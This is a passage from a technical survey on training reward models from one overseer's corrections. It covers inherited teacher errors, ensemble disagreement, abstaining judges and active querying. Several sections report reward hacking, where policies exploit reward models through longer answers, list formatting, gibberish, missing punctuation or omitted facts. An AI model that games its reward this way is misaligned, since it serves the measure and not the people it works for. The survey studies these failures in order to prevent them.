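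The numbers match because of the Pythagorean theorem. The student's scores are the closest it can get to the overseer's, so the difference between them is at right angles to anything the student could represent, including the student's own error. The square of that difference plus the square of the student's error therefore equals the square of the overseer's error.

Earlier proofs needed several assumptions to make this work:

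- The student must be able to represent the correct answer. In the example it can, because quality depends only on tone.
- The set of functions available to the student must be convex, meaning that a blend of any two of them is also available. Modern classifiers usually violate this.
- Training must bring the student close to the best available imitation of the teacher. Otherwise ε can be larger than the misfit, and the inequality guarantees no improvement.

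Xu and colleagues remove the first two assumptions by averaging over the randomness in training, including which teacher it produces. In their version, ε disappears when the student's predictions match the average of the predictions of all the teachers that could have led to it. Averaging removes whatever varies from one teacher to another, much as it did with the clinicians.

But averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every possible teacher makes. If the overseer would reject late refunds no matter which replies came up for review, a student that matches the average will reject them too.

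### Which mistakes a student inherits

The student that uses tone and subject is more capable than the simpler student but judges worse, with an error of 2.75 compared with 0.5. The overseer scores replies about deliveries too generously, and this student can use the subject to copy that mistake, so it learns to give those replies 3 extra points. The misfit is only 0.25, and so is the improvement.

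Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general version of this for students that learn linearly from their teachers' labels. The student inherits the part of a teacher's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other. The student's error is higher when the teachers' largest error lies in a direction the student can represent.

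We can't tell from an overseer's accuracy how good a reward model trained on their verdicts will be. An overseer who makes many scattered mistakes might teach a model better than one who makes fewer mistakes, all of them about refunds.

Without some correct labels, a developer can't tell whether a student is more accurate than its teacher, however many outputs they collect. Li and Cai construct two possible worlds in which the inputs, the teachers' labels and the trained students are identical and only the true answers differ. In one world, the student trained on the first teacher's labels has an error 1 higher than that teacher's, and in the other its error is 3 lower.

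Their experiments are all synthetic, and the proofs don't cover the ordinary fine-tuning of a language model. Still, the basic mechanism fits Yue and Vance's finding that mistakes about a type of question spread to new questions far more than scattered mistakes do.

The number of labels matters too. Zeinalpour and Najafi studied a student that was the same kind of model as its teacher and was trained until it fitted every label the teacher gave it. It could beat the teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. With too few it didn't learn enough, and with too many it reproduced the teacher's noise. They point to a study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding teacher-labeled examples eventually removed the student's advantage. When Zeinalpour and Najafi gave the student more features than the teacher, they found conditions in which extra labels kept helping.

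This is a reason to be cautious about a common shortcut. A developer who has 30 corrections from an overseer might build a judge from them, have the judge label 100,000 outputs, and train a reward model on those labels. Because all the labels come from one judge, the reward model may only learn to copy that judge more exactly, even though the number of labels makes the data look reliable.

### Cases that the teacher rarely saw

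Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, tested student models whose teachers had learned from unbalanced data. For example, if most pictures of cows show pastures and most pictures of camels show deserts, a model may use the background to tell the animals apart. Minority examples, such as a cow in a desert, would correct this error.

The researchers varied the share of minority examples in the teacher's training data and in the data that the teacher labeled for the student. In the simplest case of their theory, the teacher labels plenty of examples and the two models represent the background in unrelated ways. The errors are then proportional to

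teacher: p + m(t − l)²

student: 1 + m(u − l)²

where l, u and t are the minority shares in the teacher's training data, the student's data and the test data. The number p reflects how complicated the teacher's representation of the background is, and m reflects how different the two groups look to the teacher.

With p = 2, m = 20, l = 0.4 and t = 0.5, the teacher's error is 2.2. If the minority share in the student's data is also 0.4, the student's error is 1.0, less than half the teacher's. If the share is only 0.1, the student's error is 2.8, higher than the teacher's no matter how many more examples the teacher labels. Roughly, the teacher's background-related mistakes cancel out best when the student sees the same mix of cases as the teacher did.

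Experiments with five pretrained image models and four datasets broadly agreed. When the teacher had learned from balanced data, students gained more if their own data was balanced too. If the teacher had learned from the original, unbalanced data, students beat it on average when their own data was equally unbalanced, but gained less as the researchers added minority examples.

That last result is surprising, because developers usually add rare cases to make a model more reliable. Suppose only 5 of an overseer's 100 corrections concern refunds, and the developer has a judge label a new set of replies, half of them about refunds. The new set covers refunds much better, but the judge has little information about refunds, so the reward model might improve on the judge less than it would with the original mix.

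The study tests a milder problem than a person's fixed misconception. In its theory, the teacher's training labels are noisy but correct on average, and the teacher makes mistakes because it has too few examples. An overseer who always misapplies the refund limit gives the wrong label every time, so collecting more of those labels wouldn't help.

Liu and colleagues also tried retraining the student, after the usual training, on the examples where it was most confident, with a smaller penalty for disagreeing with labels it gave low probability. This raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons and, in the three datasets where they could measure it, average accuracy on the worst-served group. But when the teacher's data was unbalanced, the student's confident examples included fewer minority cases, so part of the improvement came from leaving those cases out.

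In a reward model, this remedy would favor the model's existing predictions over the overseer's labels. That is useful when a label is a mistake, but it may also override labels that accurately reflect an overseer's unusual taste.

### When the overseer's taste is the standard

In almost all of these studies, answers can be checked against something other than the teacher's opinion, such as a diagnosis or the animal in a picture. There may be no such standard for a support overseer's verdicts on style. If the overseer dislikes exclamation marks and the reward model scores replies higher for using them, the model has failed to learn what the overseer wanted, even if most people would prefer those replies.

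In the example of the four support replies, suppose the overseer really does value replies about deliveries more, and the company has decided that the overseer's scores define quality. The overseer's error is then zero by definition. The student using only tone now has an error of 2.5, and the one using tone and subject has an error of 0.25. The tone-only student used to be the better one but is now the worse one, although neither student's scores have changed. The inequality can't guarantee an improvement here, because the overseer has no error to remove.

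A model can still improve on an overseer's individual verdicts if the standard is the overseer's usual opinion rather than what they said on one day. By that standard, the model should remove the overseer's slips but keep their stable tastes. A developer can estimate how much of each the model has removed by having the overseer rate the same replies twice. If the slips are independent and the two sets of ratings have a correlation of r, a perfect model of the overseer's stable opinion would have a correlation of √r with either set.

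Goldberg's models correlated 0.77 on average with the clinicians' ratings. If a clinician's repeated ratings correlated 0.59 with each other, 0.77 would be the highest correlation a model could reach, and a model at 0.77 would have dropped only the clinician's inconsistency. If they correlated 0.81, a perfect model would reach 0.90, so a model at 0.77 would also be missing part of the clinician's stable judgment. Goldberg cites earlier research in which simple models often predicted clinicians about as well as the clinicians' own consistency allowed, which suggests that such models usually lose little of that stable judgment.

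There is hardly any evidence on whether bootstrapping helps when the standard is a matter of opinion. Kaufmann and Wittmann found an average gain of 0.03 for subjective standards, such as another physician's judgment and faculty ratings of students, but they had only four tasks, and the margin of error runs from −0.19 to 0.25. None of this tests whether a model can represent a person's own taste better than that person's individual verdicts do.

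Research on courts shows that differences between people can count as either information or error. *The Judge Variable* (2025) describes a model that predicted case outcomes with 65% accuracy from the judges' surnames alone. A judge's personal leanings are useful to a lawyer who wants to predict a ruling, and the paper argues for including them in the model. But they are a fault in the system to someone who thinks similar cases should have similar outcomes. A reward model's developer has to choose between these views of an overseer's leanings for each kind of verdict.

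If the developer decides to respect the overseer's taste, they should check the replies on which the reward model and the overseer disagree. Suppose the overseer judges 20 of these again, without seeing the earlier verdicts or the model's scores, and gives the original verdict on 17. Then most of the disagreements weren't slips by the overseer, and a model that overruled all 20 verdicts was mostly removing tastes it should have kept.

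## Detecting extrapolation from disagreement between reward models

A developer can compare a reward model with its overseer only on outputs the overseer has judged. For other outputs, a common check is to train several reward models on the same corrections and compare their scores. Researchers call these models an ensemble and treat large differences between their scores as a warning that the scores are guesses.

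The reward models in an ensemble can disagree only if their training differs in some way. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five copies of one pretrained model on identical data. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. Models trained this way should give similar scores when the corrections determine the answer, but may give different scores when they don't.

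### Five scores for two drafts

Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the twenty support replies, where all four rejected replies were both curt and about refunds. A customer then complains about a late parcel. One draft apologizes and gives a new delivery date, much like the replies the overseer approved. The other is even warmer and offers a refund. Models that learned to penalize curtness score the refund draft high, while models that learned to penalize the subject of refunds score it low.

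| | Delivery draft | Refund draft |
|---|---|---|
| Five scores | 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | −1, 1, 3, 4, 5 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Minimum | 1.8 | −1 |
| Variance | 0.02 | 4.64 |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 1.99 | 0.08 |

Coste and colleagues compared three ways of combining the scores into one reward. A developer can take the mean, take the minimum, or compute

mean − λ · variance,

where λ sets how much disagreement costs. A λ of 0.5 worked best in their best-of-n tests. In the example, the mean favors the refund draft and the other two rules favor the delivery draft. The cautious rules aren't necessarily right. If the overseer only minded curtness, they reject the better reply because nobody has approved one like it before.

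The members' scores must also be on the same scale. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between a member's scores, so one member might score everything 3 points lower than the others and always have the minimum score. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) prevents this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

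These offsets can make up most of the apparent disagreement. Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, trained ten reward models identically and had them score answers from 1 to 20. On reasoning questions, the variance of the better answer's score averaged 4.71, but the variance of the gap between the better and worse answers' scores averaged 0.09. On chat questions, the figures were 4.22 and 2.37. The variance of the gap is therefore a more useful warning than the variance of a single answer's score.

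### What ensembles prevented

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a simulated overseer and trained much smaller reward models on its preferences. In some tests they flipped 25% of those preferences at random. They used best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers.

An ensemble's final result was about 75% better than the average result from a single reward model with the flipped verdicts, and about 30% better without them. Neither the minimum nor the variance penalty led to overoptimization in these tests, but the mean did when the verdicts were noisy.

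In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization without eliminating it. Combining them with a small penalty for moving away from the original policy prevented overoptimization without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which did lower performance.

Combining the five members helped a lot even though they all learned from the same flipped verdicts, perhaps because each generalizes differently from an isolated flip, so they rarely all overrate the same new answer. An overseer's occasional slips might partly cancel out in the same way. But the experiment couldn't test the effect of consistent mistakes, because the simulated overseer's preferences defined what counted as good. It also used about 46,000 prompts, far more than one person could review.

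### Outputs that every member overrated

Eisenstein and colleagues looked more closely at what ensembles miss, using human preferences. They pretrained five small language models with different seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times, for a total of 25 reward models for each task and model size. The models were about equally accurate on held-out examples. But when two models pretrained with different seeds each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different answers more than half the time.

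Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with a single reward model beat the original policy 85.3% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model. An ensemble raised this to 87.3% when its members shared their pretraining and to 90% when they didn't. Few developers can afford to pretrain a language model five times, so the members of most ensembles share their pretraining.

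Even the better ensembles had failures that all five members shared:

- When the researchers trained a chat assistant against the ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose from about 8% in the human preference data to about 50%.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length, and the longest sequence they shared with the original post also doubled.
- When the reward was for factual consistency, news summaries became shorter and left out numbers. A summary with fewer details has fewer chances to be wrong.

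The longer summaries exaggerate the annotators' slight preference for length. The lists are harder to explain, because they were about equally common among preferred and rejected answers.

### Why the members agree far from the data

Ensembles usually estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad outputs, where small differences between members change how an output is classified. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that optimization can push outputs far from this boundary, into regions where every member extrapolates in the same wrong direction.

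The members don't even need to give the same score. Suppose the training examples are all under 200 words and longer ones are slightly better. Five members learn to add 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 points per 100 words. For an answer of L hundred words, the mean score is L and the variance is 0.02L². With λ = 0.5, the penalized reward is

L − 0.01L²,

which keeps rising until the answer reaches 5,000 words. The minimum, 0.8L, never stops rising. The disagreement does grow with length, but all five members still favor the longer answer.

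Sharing parts between members makes the problem worse. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, a 2026 robotics study, examined an ensemble in which five small output layers read the same internal state, so they can't disagree about information missing from that state. The study reports that using five fully separate models instead halved the ratio of actual error to spread, although the separate models also had 3.5 times as many parameters.

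Ensemble members can also agree on a question that the corrections do not settle at all. In the example of the twenty replies, a learner that penalizes large squared weights always gives curtness and refunds equal negative weight. Five simple models fitted this way would give a warm refund reply the same score whatever their random seeds, because of the penalty rather than anything the overseer said. Training each model on a different random sample of the replies would barely reduce the agreement, because curtness and refunds go together in every sample.

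### Members that share an overseer's mistake

A customer asks for a refund on day 20, past the overseer's mistaken 14-day limit. One draft correctly promises the refund and the other refuses it. If the corrections include enough of these mistakes, the five members might score the refusal 2.8, 2.9, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.2, and the promise about −2. The refusal wins under all three rules. The members agree because the overseer made the mistake consistently, so the variance is 0.02, the same as for the familiar delivery draft.

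Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. In a simple version of their model, each member's error is c + uⱼ, where c is an error that all members share and uⱼ is that member's own error. If these are independent and there are J members, then

variance of the mean score's error = Var(c) + Var(u)/J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1)/J.

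The shared error doesn't appear in the second formula, so an ensemble whose members disagree more can still be much more accurate. With five members, suppose Var(c) = 1 and Var(u) = 0.1. The expected disagreement is 0.08, and the mean score's error has a variance of 1.02. If instead Var(c) = 0 and Var(u) = 1, the expected disagreement rises to 0.8, but the error variance falls to 0.2.

Afrin and Shihab also prove that no analysis of the scores alone can detect the shared error. The same scores could come from a good output or from a bad one that every member overrates by the same amount. If the company really had a 14-day limit, the overseer's corrections and the five members' scores would be the same, so the developer still needs an outside check, such as the refund policy.

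The outside check has its own errors. If a developer uses a stronger AI judge as the standard, they can't distinguish random errors in that judge's scores from an error shared by the whole ensemble. Afrin and Shihab suggest using two checks that work differently, such as an exact verifier and a separate judge, so that their errors are less likely to coincide.

This theory also limits methods that discourage a policy from moving towards answers whose reward is uncertain. In a simulation with three possible answers, Banerjee and colleagues found that the policy ended up worse than its starting point 39% of the time when uncertainty was ignored, and 0.15% of the time when it was taken into account. But they assume that the reward models' errors relative to the true reward average zero, which isn't the case when an overseer makes a consistent mistake.

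Building an ensemble from different language models might expose more of the mistakes that come from pretraining, but the evidence is mixed. *Ensemble-Based Uncertainty Estimation for Code Correctness Estimation* (2026) found that one model can repeatedly write programs with the same bug, while other models usually make different mistakes, so disagreement between models can expose an error that a single model makes confidently. But *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. Neither study fitted its models to one overseer's corrections, which would add that person's mistakes to any the models already shared.

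### Searching for outputs that one model overrates

A developer can use disagreement between reward models to search for unfamiliar outputs instead of waiting for them to appear. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to write answers that one reward model scored highly and another scored very low. They required the first model to score each answer above its average score for ordinary answers to the same prompt.

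This exposed weaknesses in three leading reward models of the time. One gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the third to answers with no punctuation. Human judges compared these answers with ordinary ones and confirmed that the reward model had preferred the worse answer in 79% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

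The researchers then added about 1,000 of these answers to the training data, labeled as worse than ordinary ones, and retrained the reward model. After two rounds, the search no longer found successful attacks. Policies trained against the new reward models kept improving for two to three times as many steps as usual. The process took about three times as much compute as ordinary training. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the results worse.

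They also measured how well disagreement predicted quality. The correlation was −0.05 among ordinary answers, which is close to none, and −0.70 among the answers found by the search. Part of the stronger correlation may come from the measure, which gives extra weight to a low score from the second model. It would predict poor quality whenever the second model was right, even if disagreement itself added nothing. Still, the results suggest that large disagreements are a useful warning and small ones are mostly noise.

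A developer with one overseer should be careful about copying the automatic labels, because the overseer might want something most people dislike, such as answers without punctuation for text messages. The search also can't find an output that both reward models overrate, such as a refusal based on the 14-day limit.

### Scores with a distribution instead of a single number

The mean, the minimum and the variance penalty look like separate rules, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula. They start from a distributional reward model, which gives each output a range of possible rewards with a probability for each. An ensemble is a rough version of this, with each member's score counted as equally likely. The cautious reward is then

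r̃ = −β · log E[e^(−r/β)],

where E is the average over possible rewards r. The exponential gives low rewards extra weight, and β controls how much. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean. As β approaches zero, r̃ approaches the minimum. If the rewards follow a normal distribution, r̃ is exactly the mean minus the variance divided by 2β, so λ = 1/(2β).

The scores for the refund draft, −1, 1, 3, 4 and 5, show why the shape of the distribution matters. With β = 0.5, λ is 1 and the variance penalty gives 2.4 − 4.64 = −2.24, which is lower than any member's score. The full formula gives −0.20. A variance penalty with a large λ can therefore lower the reward for disagreement more than even the lowest member's score would justify.

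Hahami and colleagues also calculate the error from estimating disagreement with only a few ensemble members. If the scores are normally distributed, the relative error in a variance estimated from K members is √(2/(K − 1)), or about 71% for five. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. The paper is theoretical, so it doesn't show that the formula leads to better policies.

A wide distribution can result from an inconsistent overseer as well as from a model that lacks information. In *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model*, Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) try to separate the two causes. Each of their reward models predicts a mean and a standard deviation, with the standard deviation meant to capture variation in people's ratings. Disagreement between three such models indicates where the models lack information.

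The distinction is useful because more corrections should reduce the second kind of uncertainty but not the first. But the two can be hard to distinguish with only one overseer. Suppose the overseer approves one brief reply and rejects another. This may be a slip, or the overseer may have a rule about brevity that depends on something the model hasn't noticed. Either would look like inconsistency to a model that treats the replies as alike. Lou and colleagues note that the two kinds are usually hard to tell apart.

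### Uncertainty about one user's weights

Personal reward models raise a narrower question, which is how much a few choices reveal about the weights that represent a user's tastes. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, estimate a distribution for each user instead of a single set of weights. Their method, variational reward factorization, works like this:

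1. A network turns each of the user's choices into a normal distribution over possible tastes, with a mean and a variance.
2. The method combines these distributions, giving more influence to choices with a smaller variance.
3. It compares the result with several shared preference styles, which are also distributions, and gives the closest styles the largest weights.
4. If the styles disagree about a new pair of answers, it moves the predicted probability towards 50%.

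The combined variance for the user is

σ_u² = 1 / Σᵢ (1/σᵢ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance from choice i. If each choice has a variance of 1, three choices give 0.33 and nineteen give 0.05. The researchers' examples fit this pattern, with a much wider distribution for a user with 3 choices than for one with 19, although both had consistent tastes.

However, this formula does not widen the distribution when the choices conflict. Two choices with a variance of 1 each give a combined variance of 0.5 whether they point to the same taste or to opposite ones. In the researchers' examples, a user with mixed tastes got a wider distribution than a consistent user with the same number of choices, but the difference must have come from the variances the network gave the individual choices.

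Step 4 accounts for mixed tastes more directly. Suppose a user's weight is split evenly between two styles. One favors answer A by 4 points, and the other favors answer B by 2. On average, A leads by 1 point, which would normally mean a 73% chance that the user prefers A. Because the styles disagree strongly, the method lowers this to about 62%. If both styles favored A by 1 point, the prediction would stay at 73%.

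The method was tested with a small Qwen model on users it hadn't trained on. It predicted 95.1% of simulated users' choices, compared with 90.5% for a non-personalized model. The gains were again smaller on real people. Accuracy on PRISM was 61.6%, up from 60.2%. On Reddit summaries, in the larger of two data settings, it was 62.4%, up 2 points.

The method improved the predicted probabilities more than the accuracy. On PRISM, the average difference between the predicted probability and how often the prediction was right fell from 8.4 to 2.7 percentage points. On Reddit summaries, it fell from 13.5 to 7.6 points with 100 training examples per user, but rose slightly, from 11.6 to 12.2, with 150. This suggests tracking uncertainty helps most when there is little data per user.

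None of this tests new kinds of situation, and the user's variance doesn't depend on the situation. A person with 200 choices about support replies would have a narrow distribution even when the model scores condolence messages. The method also can't capture uncertainty about a taste it doesn't represent, such as the dislike of exclamation marks in the earlier example.

### What each signal can catch

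These methods measure different things, so a low value on one doesn't make a score trustworthy. The table compares them for the case where all corrections come from one overseer.

| Signal | Unfamiliar input | Too few corrections | Inconsistent overseer | Consistent mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement within an ensemble | Sometimes, but not if members extrapolate alike | Sometimes | Partly | No |
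| Predicted variation in ratings | Not reliably | No | Yes, if similar outputs got different verdicts | No |
| Variance of one user's weights | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| Distance from the nearest correction | Yes, if the distance reflects what matters | Partly | No | No |
| Check against an outside standard | Only where the standard applies | No | Sometimes | Yes |

An ensemble doesn't directly measure how far an output is from the preference data, so Eisenstein and colleagues recommend methods that take this distance into account. A developer could estimate it simply with the text comparison that MemAlign uses to find similar corrections. If even the nearest correction is very different from the new output, the score is probably an extrapolation, even when the ensemble's members agree closely. But a refund request on day 10 looks almost identical to one on day 20, so this measure wouldn't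 reflect a difference that changes the correct verdict.

### Judges that decline to give a verdict

A judge can use a measure of uncertainty to abstain from some verdicts and pass those cases on. The main difficulty is choosing how uncertain the judge must be before it abstains. Conformal prediction sets this cutoff using examples that the developer did not use to build the judge. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) uses conformal prediction to put an interval around each score.

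Suppose an overseer and a judge have both scored 30 such outputs. The developer sorts the 30 differences between their scores by size and takes the 28th smallest, say 1.5 points. For a new output of the same kind, the overseer's score will fall within 1.5 points of the judge's at least 28/31, or about 90%, of the time. The judge could abstain whenever the range within 1.5 points of its score includes both passing and failing scores.

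*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) tested four judges on four criteria for summaries, and the promised coverage held for all 16 combinations. The number of scores the method had to leave open depended far more on the criterion than on the judge. A developer might therefore let a judge decide on some criteria and refer others to a person.

The guarantee depends on new outputs resembling the 30 examples, and extrapolation breaks that assumption. It also covers only the overall rate, so the 90% figure could still hold even if every interval for a rare kind of request, like the alerts in the Honeycomb example, were wrong.

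*Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a judge of factual answers that looks for evidence when it is uncertain and flags the case for human review if it is still uncertain. The method controls the error rate among the verdicts it accepts, but unlike factual answers, an overseer's verdicts on style may have no standard outside the overseer's own opinion.

The most detailed test of sending uncertain cases to another judge uses a stronger AI model instead of a person. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied JEV, a commercial judge that returns a verdict and a probability for each option but no explanation. If JEV's highest probability was below a cutoff, the case went to GPT-6 Astra. On 1,610 held-out pairs, this combination sent 31% of cases to GPT-6 Astra and was 0.9 percentage points more accurate than GPT-6 Astra alone, at 41% of the cost.

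On two new sets of questions, JEV alone was 14 points less accurate than GPT-6 Astra. The combination matched GPT-6 Astra exactly, but it had to pass on 74% of the 570 pairs. Choosing the cutoffs also used 100 labeled examples from each new set. An overseer would have to supply a similar number for each new kind of case, which may be more than the number of original corrections.

JEV's confidence was less useful for detecting its errors when writing style was misleading. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, low confidence identified errors with a score of 0.84 when the two answers had similar styles and 0.76 when the wrong answer was more elaborately written. On long prose without a reference answer, every language-model judge tested performed close to chance but was still confident. This is a concern for support replies and other writing that has no answer key.

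Passing a case to another judge helps only if that judge doesn't share the mistake. Li and colleagues cite a study by Rao and Callison-Burch in which three other AI judges repeated nearly all of JEV's most confident errors. Referring cases to the overseer would avoid errors that only AI judges share. But a judge that had learned the 14-day limit would confidently reject a refund on day 20, so it would rarely refer the case. If it did, the overseer would reject the refund again.

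## Asking the person about situations that have not happened yet

Besides having a judge refer uncertain cases to the overseer as they turn up, a developer can make up unfamiliar cases and collect the overseer's verdicts in advance. For example, four rules about curtness and refunds fit the twenty support replies equally well. The developer could ask the overseer to judge one warm reply about a refund and one curt reply about a delivery. Each of the four possible pairs of verdicts matches exactly one of those rules.

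Mindermann, Shah and colleagues (2018), in *Active Inverse Reward Design*, measure how useful a question is by

information = H(answer) − E[H(answer | true preferences)],

where H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance of yes or no and 0 for a certain answer. If the four rules are equally likely, the verdict on the warm refund reply could go either way, but each rule fixes it, so the question is worth 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Another warm delivery reply is worth nothing because every rule approves it. A choice between two replies that the overseer likes equally is also worth nothing (1 − 1 = 0). The answer is hard to predict, but it would be just as hard to predict if the developer knew the overseer's preferences perfectly.

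### Labels for invented behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, applied this idea to agents that move around, such as a car in a video game. Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

1. Train a generative model on recordings of the environment, so that it can predict which situations occur and what each action leads to.
2. Use the model to invent short stretches of behavior.
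3. Ask the user to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Retrain an ensemble of reward models on all the labels, and return to step 2 until the user is satisfied with what the ensemble scores high and low.
5. Only then let an agent act, choosing its moves by predicted reward.

In step 2, the method searches for the behavior τ that maximizes

J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J measures how useful a label would be, p is the behavior's probability under the generative model, and λ sets how much realism counts. Reddy and colleagues use four versions of J, and each exposes a different flaw.

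| Invented behavior has | Flaw it can expose |
|---|---|
| High disagreement within the ensemble | The boundary between good and bad is in the wrong place |
| High predicted reward | The reward model overrates something that an agent would exploit |
| Low predicted reward | The labels include too few unsafe situations |
| A large distance from the behavior already labeled | The labels miss whole regions, even if the ensemble agrees about them |

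In a navigation task, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap. The early labels were neutral near the starting corner and good at the goal, which was up and to the right. The reward model extrapolated that going further up and to the right was even better, so the behavior with the highest predicted reward ended in the far corner. The user labeled that behavior neutral, which corrected the mistake before any agent could act on it.

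The users were simulated and always labeled correctly. The baselines could ask only about behavior that occurred in the training environment, where the agent rarely came near the trap. For the test, Reddy and colleagues started the agent in the opposite corner, with the trap in its way. The baseline agents failed 75% of the time, while the ReQueST agent never entered the trap. ReQueST also beat the baselines on the other two tasks, a car-racing game and recognizing handwritten digits, where the initial labels covered 5 to 9 and the test covered 0 to 4.

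When the test situations matched the training ones in the navigation and digit tasks, ReQueST did about as well as the baselines or worse, because labels for real behavior were more useful than labels for invented behavior. The value of each criterion also varied. Disagreement was the only one that mattered for navigation, while low predicted reward mattered most for racing, where unsafe situations were rare unless the method looked for them. With the digits, choosing situations far from earlier examples helped at first and later wasted questions.

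### What the generator can invent

A search for informative behavior can produce scenes that a person can't make sense of. In the racing game, ReQueST worked best when the invented behavior had to follow the generative model strictly. In the navigation task, strict realism would have kept the trap out of the queries, so the researchers set λ to zero. An overseer has a similar problem when an invented support request lacks details a real customer would give, because the verdict may depend on them.

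The generator also has to be able to produce the unfamiliar case. In the digit task, Reddy and colleagues trained it on images of all ten digits, so it could draw the digits missing from the labels. This is less of a problem for text, because a language model can write replies about almost anything. But its replies will still leave out a product the company hasn't launched unless someone describes the product to it.

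*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. An agent had to collect apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model. Only one contractor per round gave feedback for the reward model, with 500 reward sketches in the first round and 200 in the second, which took ten hours altogether. A reward sketch is a curve a person draws along a short clip to show how good each moment is.

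The resulting agent ate two of the three apples on average and fell 3 to 20 times less often during training than an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. The ordinary agent ate all three but had to fall more than 900 times to learn. Performance stopped improving after roughly 250 sketches. This is one of the few experiments in which one person's corrections define the reward, but the contractors were following instructions to score by the distance to the nearest apple, so the sketches reflected little personal taste.

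The type of correction mattered a lot. When the contractors labeled clips good, neutral or unsafe instead of giving sketches, the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Only about 10 of the 500 clips in the first round showed an agent eating an apple, so almost none of the labels gave information about the goal. An overseer who reviews hundreds of invented replies may likewise give only a few verdicts on the point that matters.

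The generative model didn't need accidents in its training data. Rahtz and colleagues removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the process, and the agent was about as safe as before. People could still mark positions near the edge as bad, which kept the agent away from it. The researchers point out that some dangers give no such warning, as when a robot holds a porcelain cup above a stone floor. The company's 30-day refund limit is similar. Requests on day 30 and day 31 look almost identical but need opposite answers, so the developer has to invent cases on both sides of the limit.

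### Searching for replies that a reward model misjudges

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) do something similar for text in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*. Their method, REFORM, starts with a policy trained to write answers that people prefer. At each step, it takes the policy's most likely continuations and picks one that the reward model scores low, while keeping the text fluent. If this works, the result is a good answer that the reward model underrates. To find bad answers that the reward model overrates, they use a policy trained on flipped preferences and pick continuations with high scores.

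They did this for the 5% of training pairs that the reward model predicted most confidently, which they expected to influence it most. They kept the new answers that the reward model ranked wrongly, added them to the data with the correct ranking and retrained. The new reward models generally handled padding, repetition and misspelled words better, but capital letters slightly worse. Accuracy on ordinary pairs fell by less than two points.

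The search was especially useful for finding good answers with low scores. Asking a language model to rewrite answers in chosen ways, such as changing their tone, found bad answers with high scores but mostly failed to find good ones with low scores. Scoring good answers too low can lead a policy to stop giving them, as happened with the policies that stopped naming the capitals of former states.

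REFORM assumes that a policy trained on the preferences writes good answers and that one trained on the flipped preferences writes bad ones, so nobody judges the new answers. This is reasonable with more than 40,000 training pairs, but a policy trained on 30 corrections would often write answers that the overseer dislikes. Pathmanathan and Huang suggest having people label the answers that the search finds, which is essential with a single overseer. They also warn that the search can't find every failure and doesn't explain the ones it finds.

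### Choosing comparisons for one user

One person can answer only so many questions, so it matters which ones a developer asks. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) presents UserAlign, a method that chooses comparisons for one user at a time. UserAlign generates a pool of answers to the user's question and tracks every taste consistent with the user's choices so far. It then asks the user to choose between the answer that currently looks best and the one that could beat it by the most under any of those tastes. Each choice rules out every taste that would have led to the opposite choice.

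They tested this on 960 people recruited online. In one condition, people compared answers to questions about food according to their own tastes. After ten comparisons, they preferred UserAlign's final answer to a default one 85.8% of the time, versus 76.7% when the pairs were chosen at random. For images, the difference after 20 comparisons was about 3 points, well within the margin of error.

UserAlign learns quickly because it treats every choice as free of mistakes, so one mistaken choice can rule out the user's real taste. It falls back on an ordinary best fit only when no taste is consistent with all the choices. It also starts over with every new question, so the study doesn't show whether ten well-chosen comparisons about dinner would help predict the same person's choices about anything else. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) studies a setup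 in which each person answers one short session of comparisons, and their answers are added to a log of earlier users' answers. Such a log could reduce the number of questions each person has to answer, but it would also fill in whatever they weren't asked about with other people's tastes.

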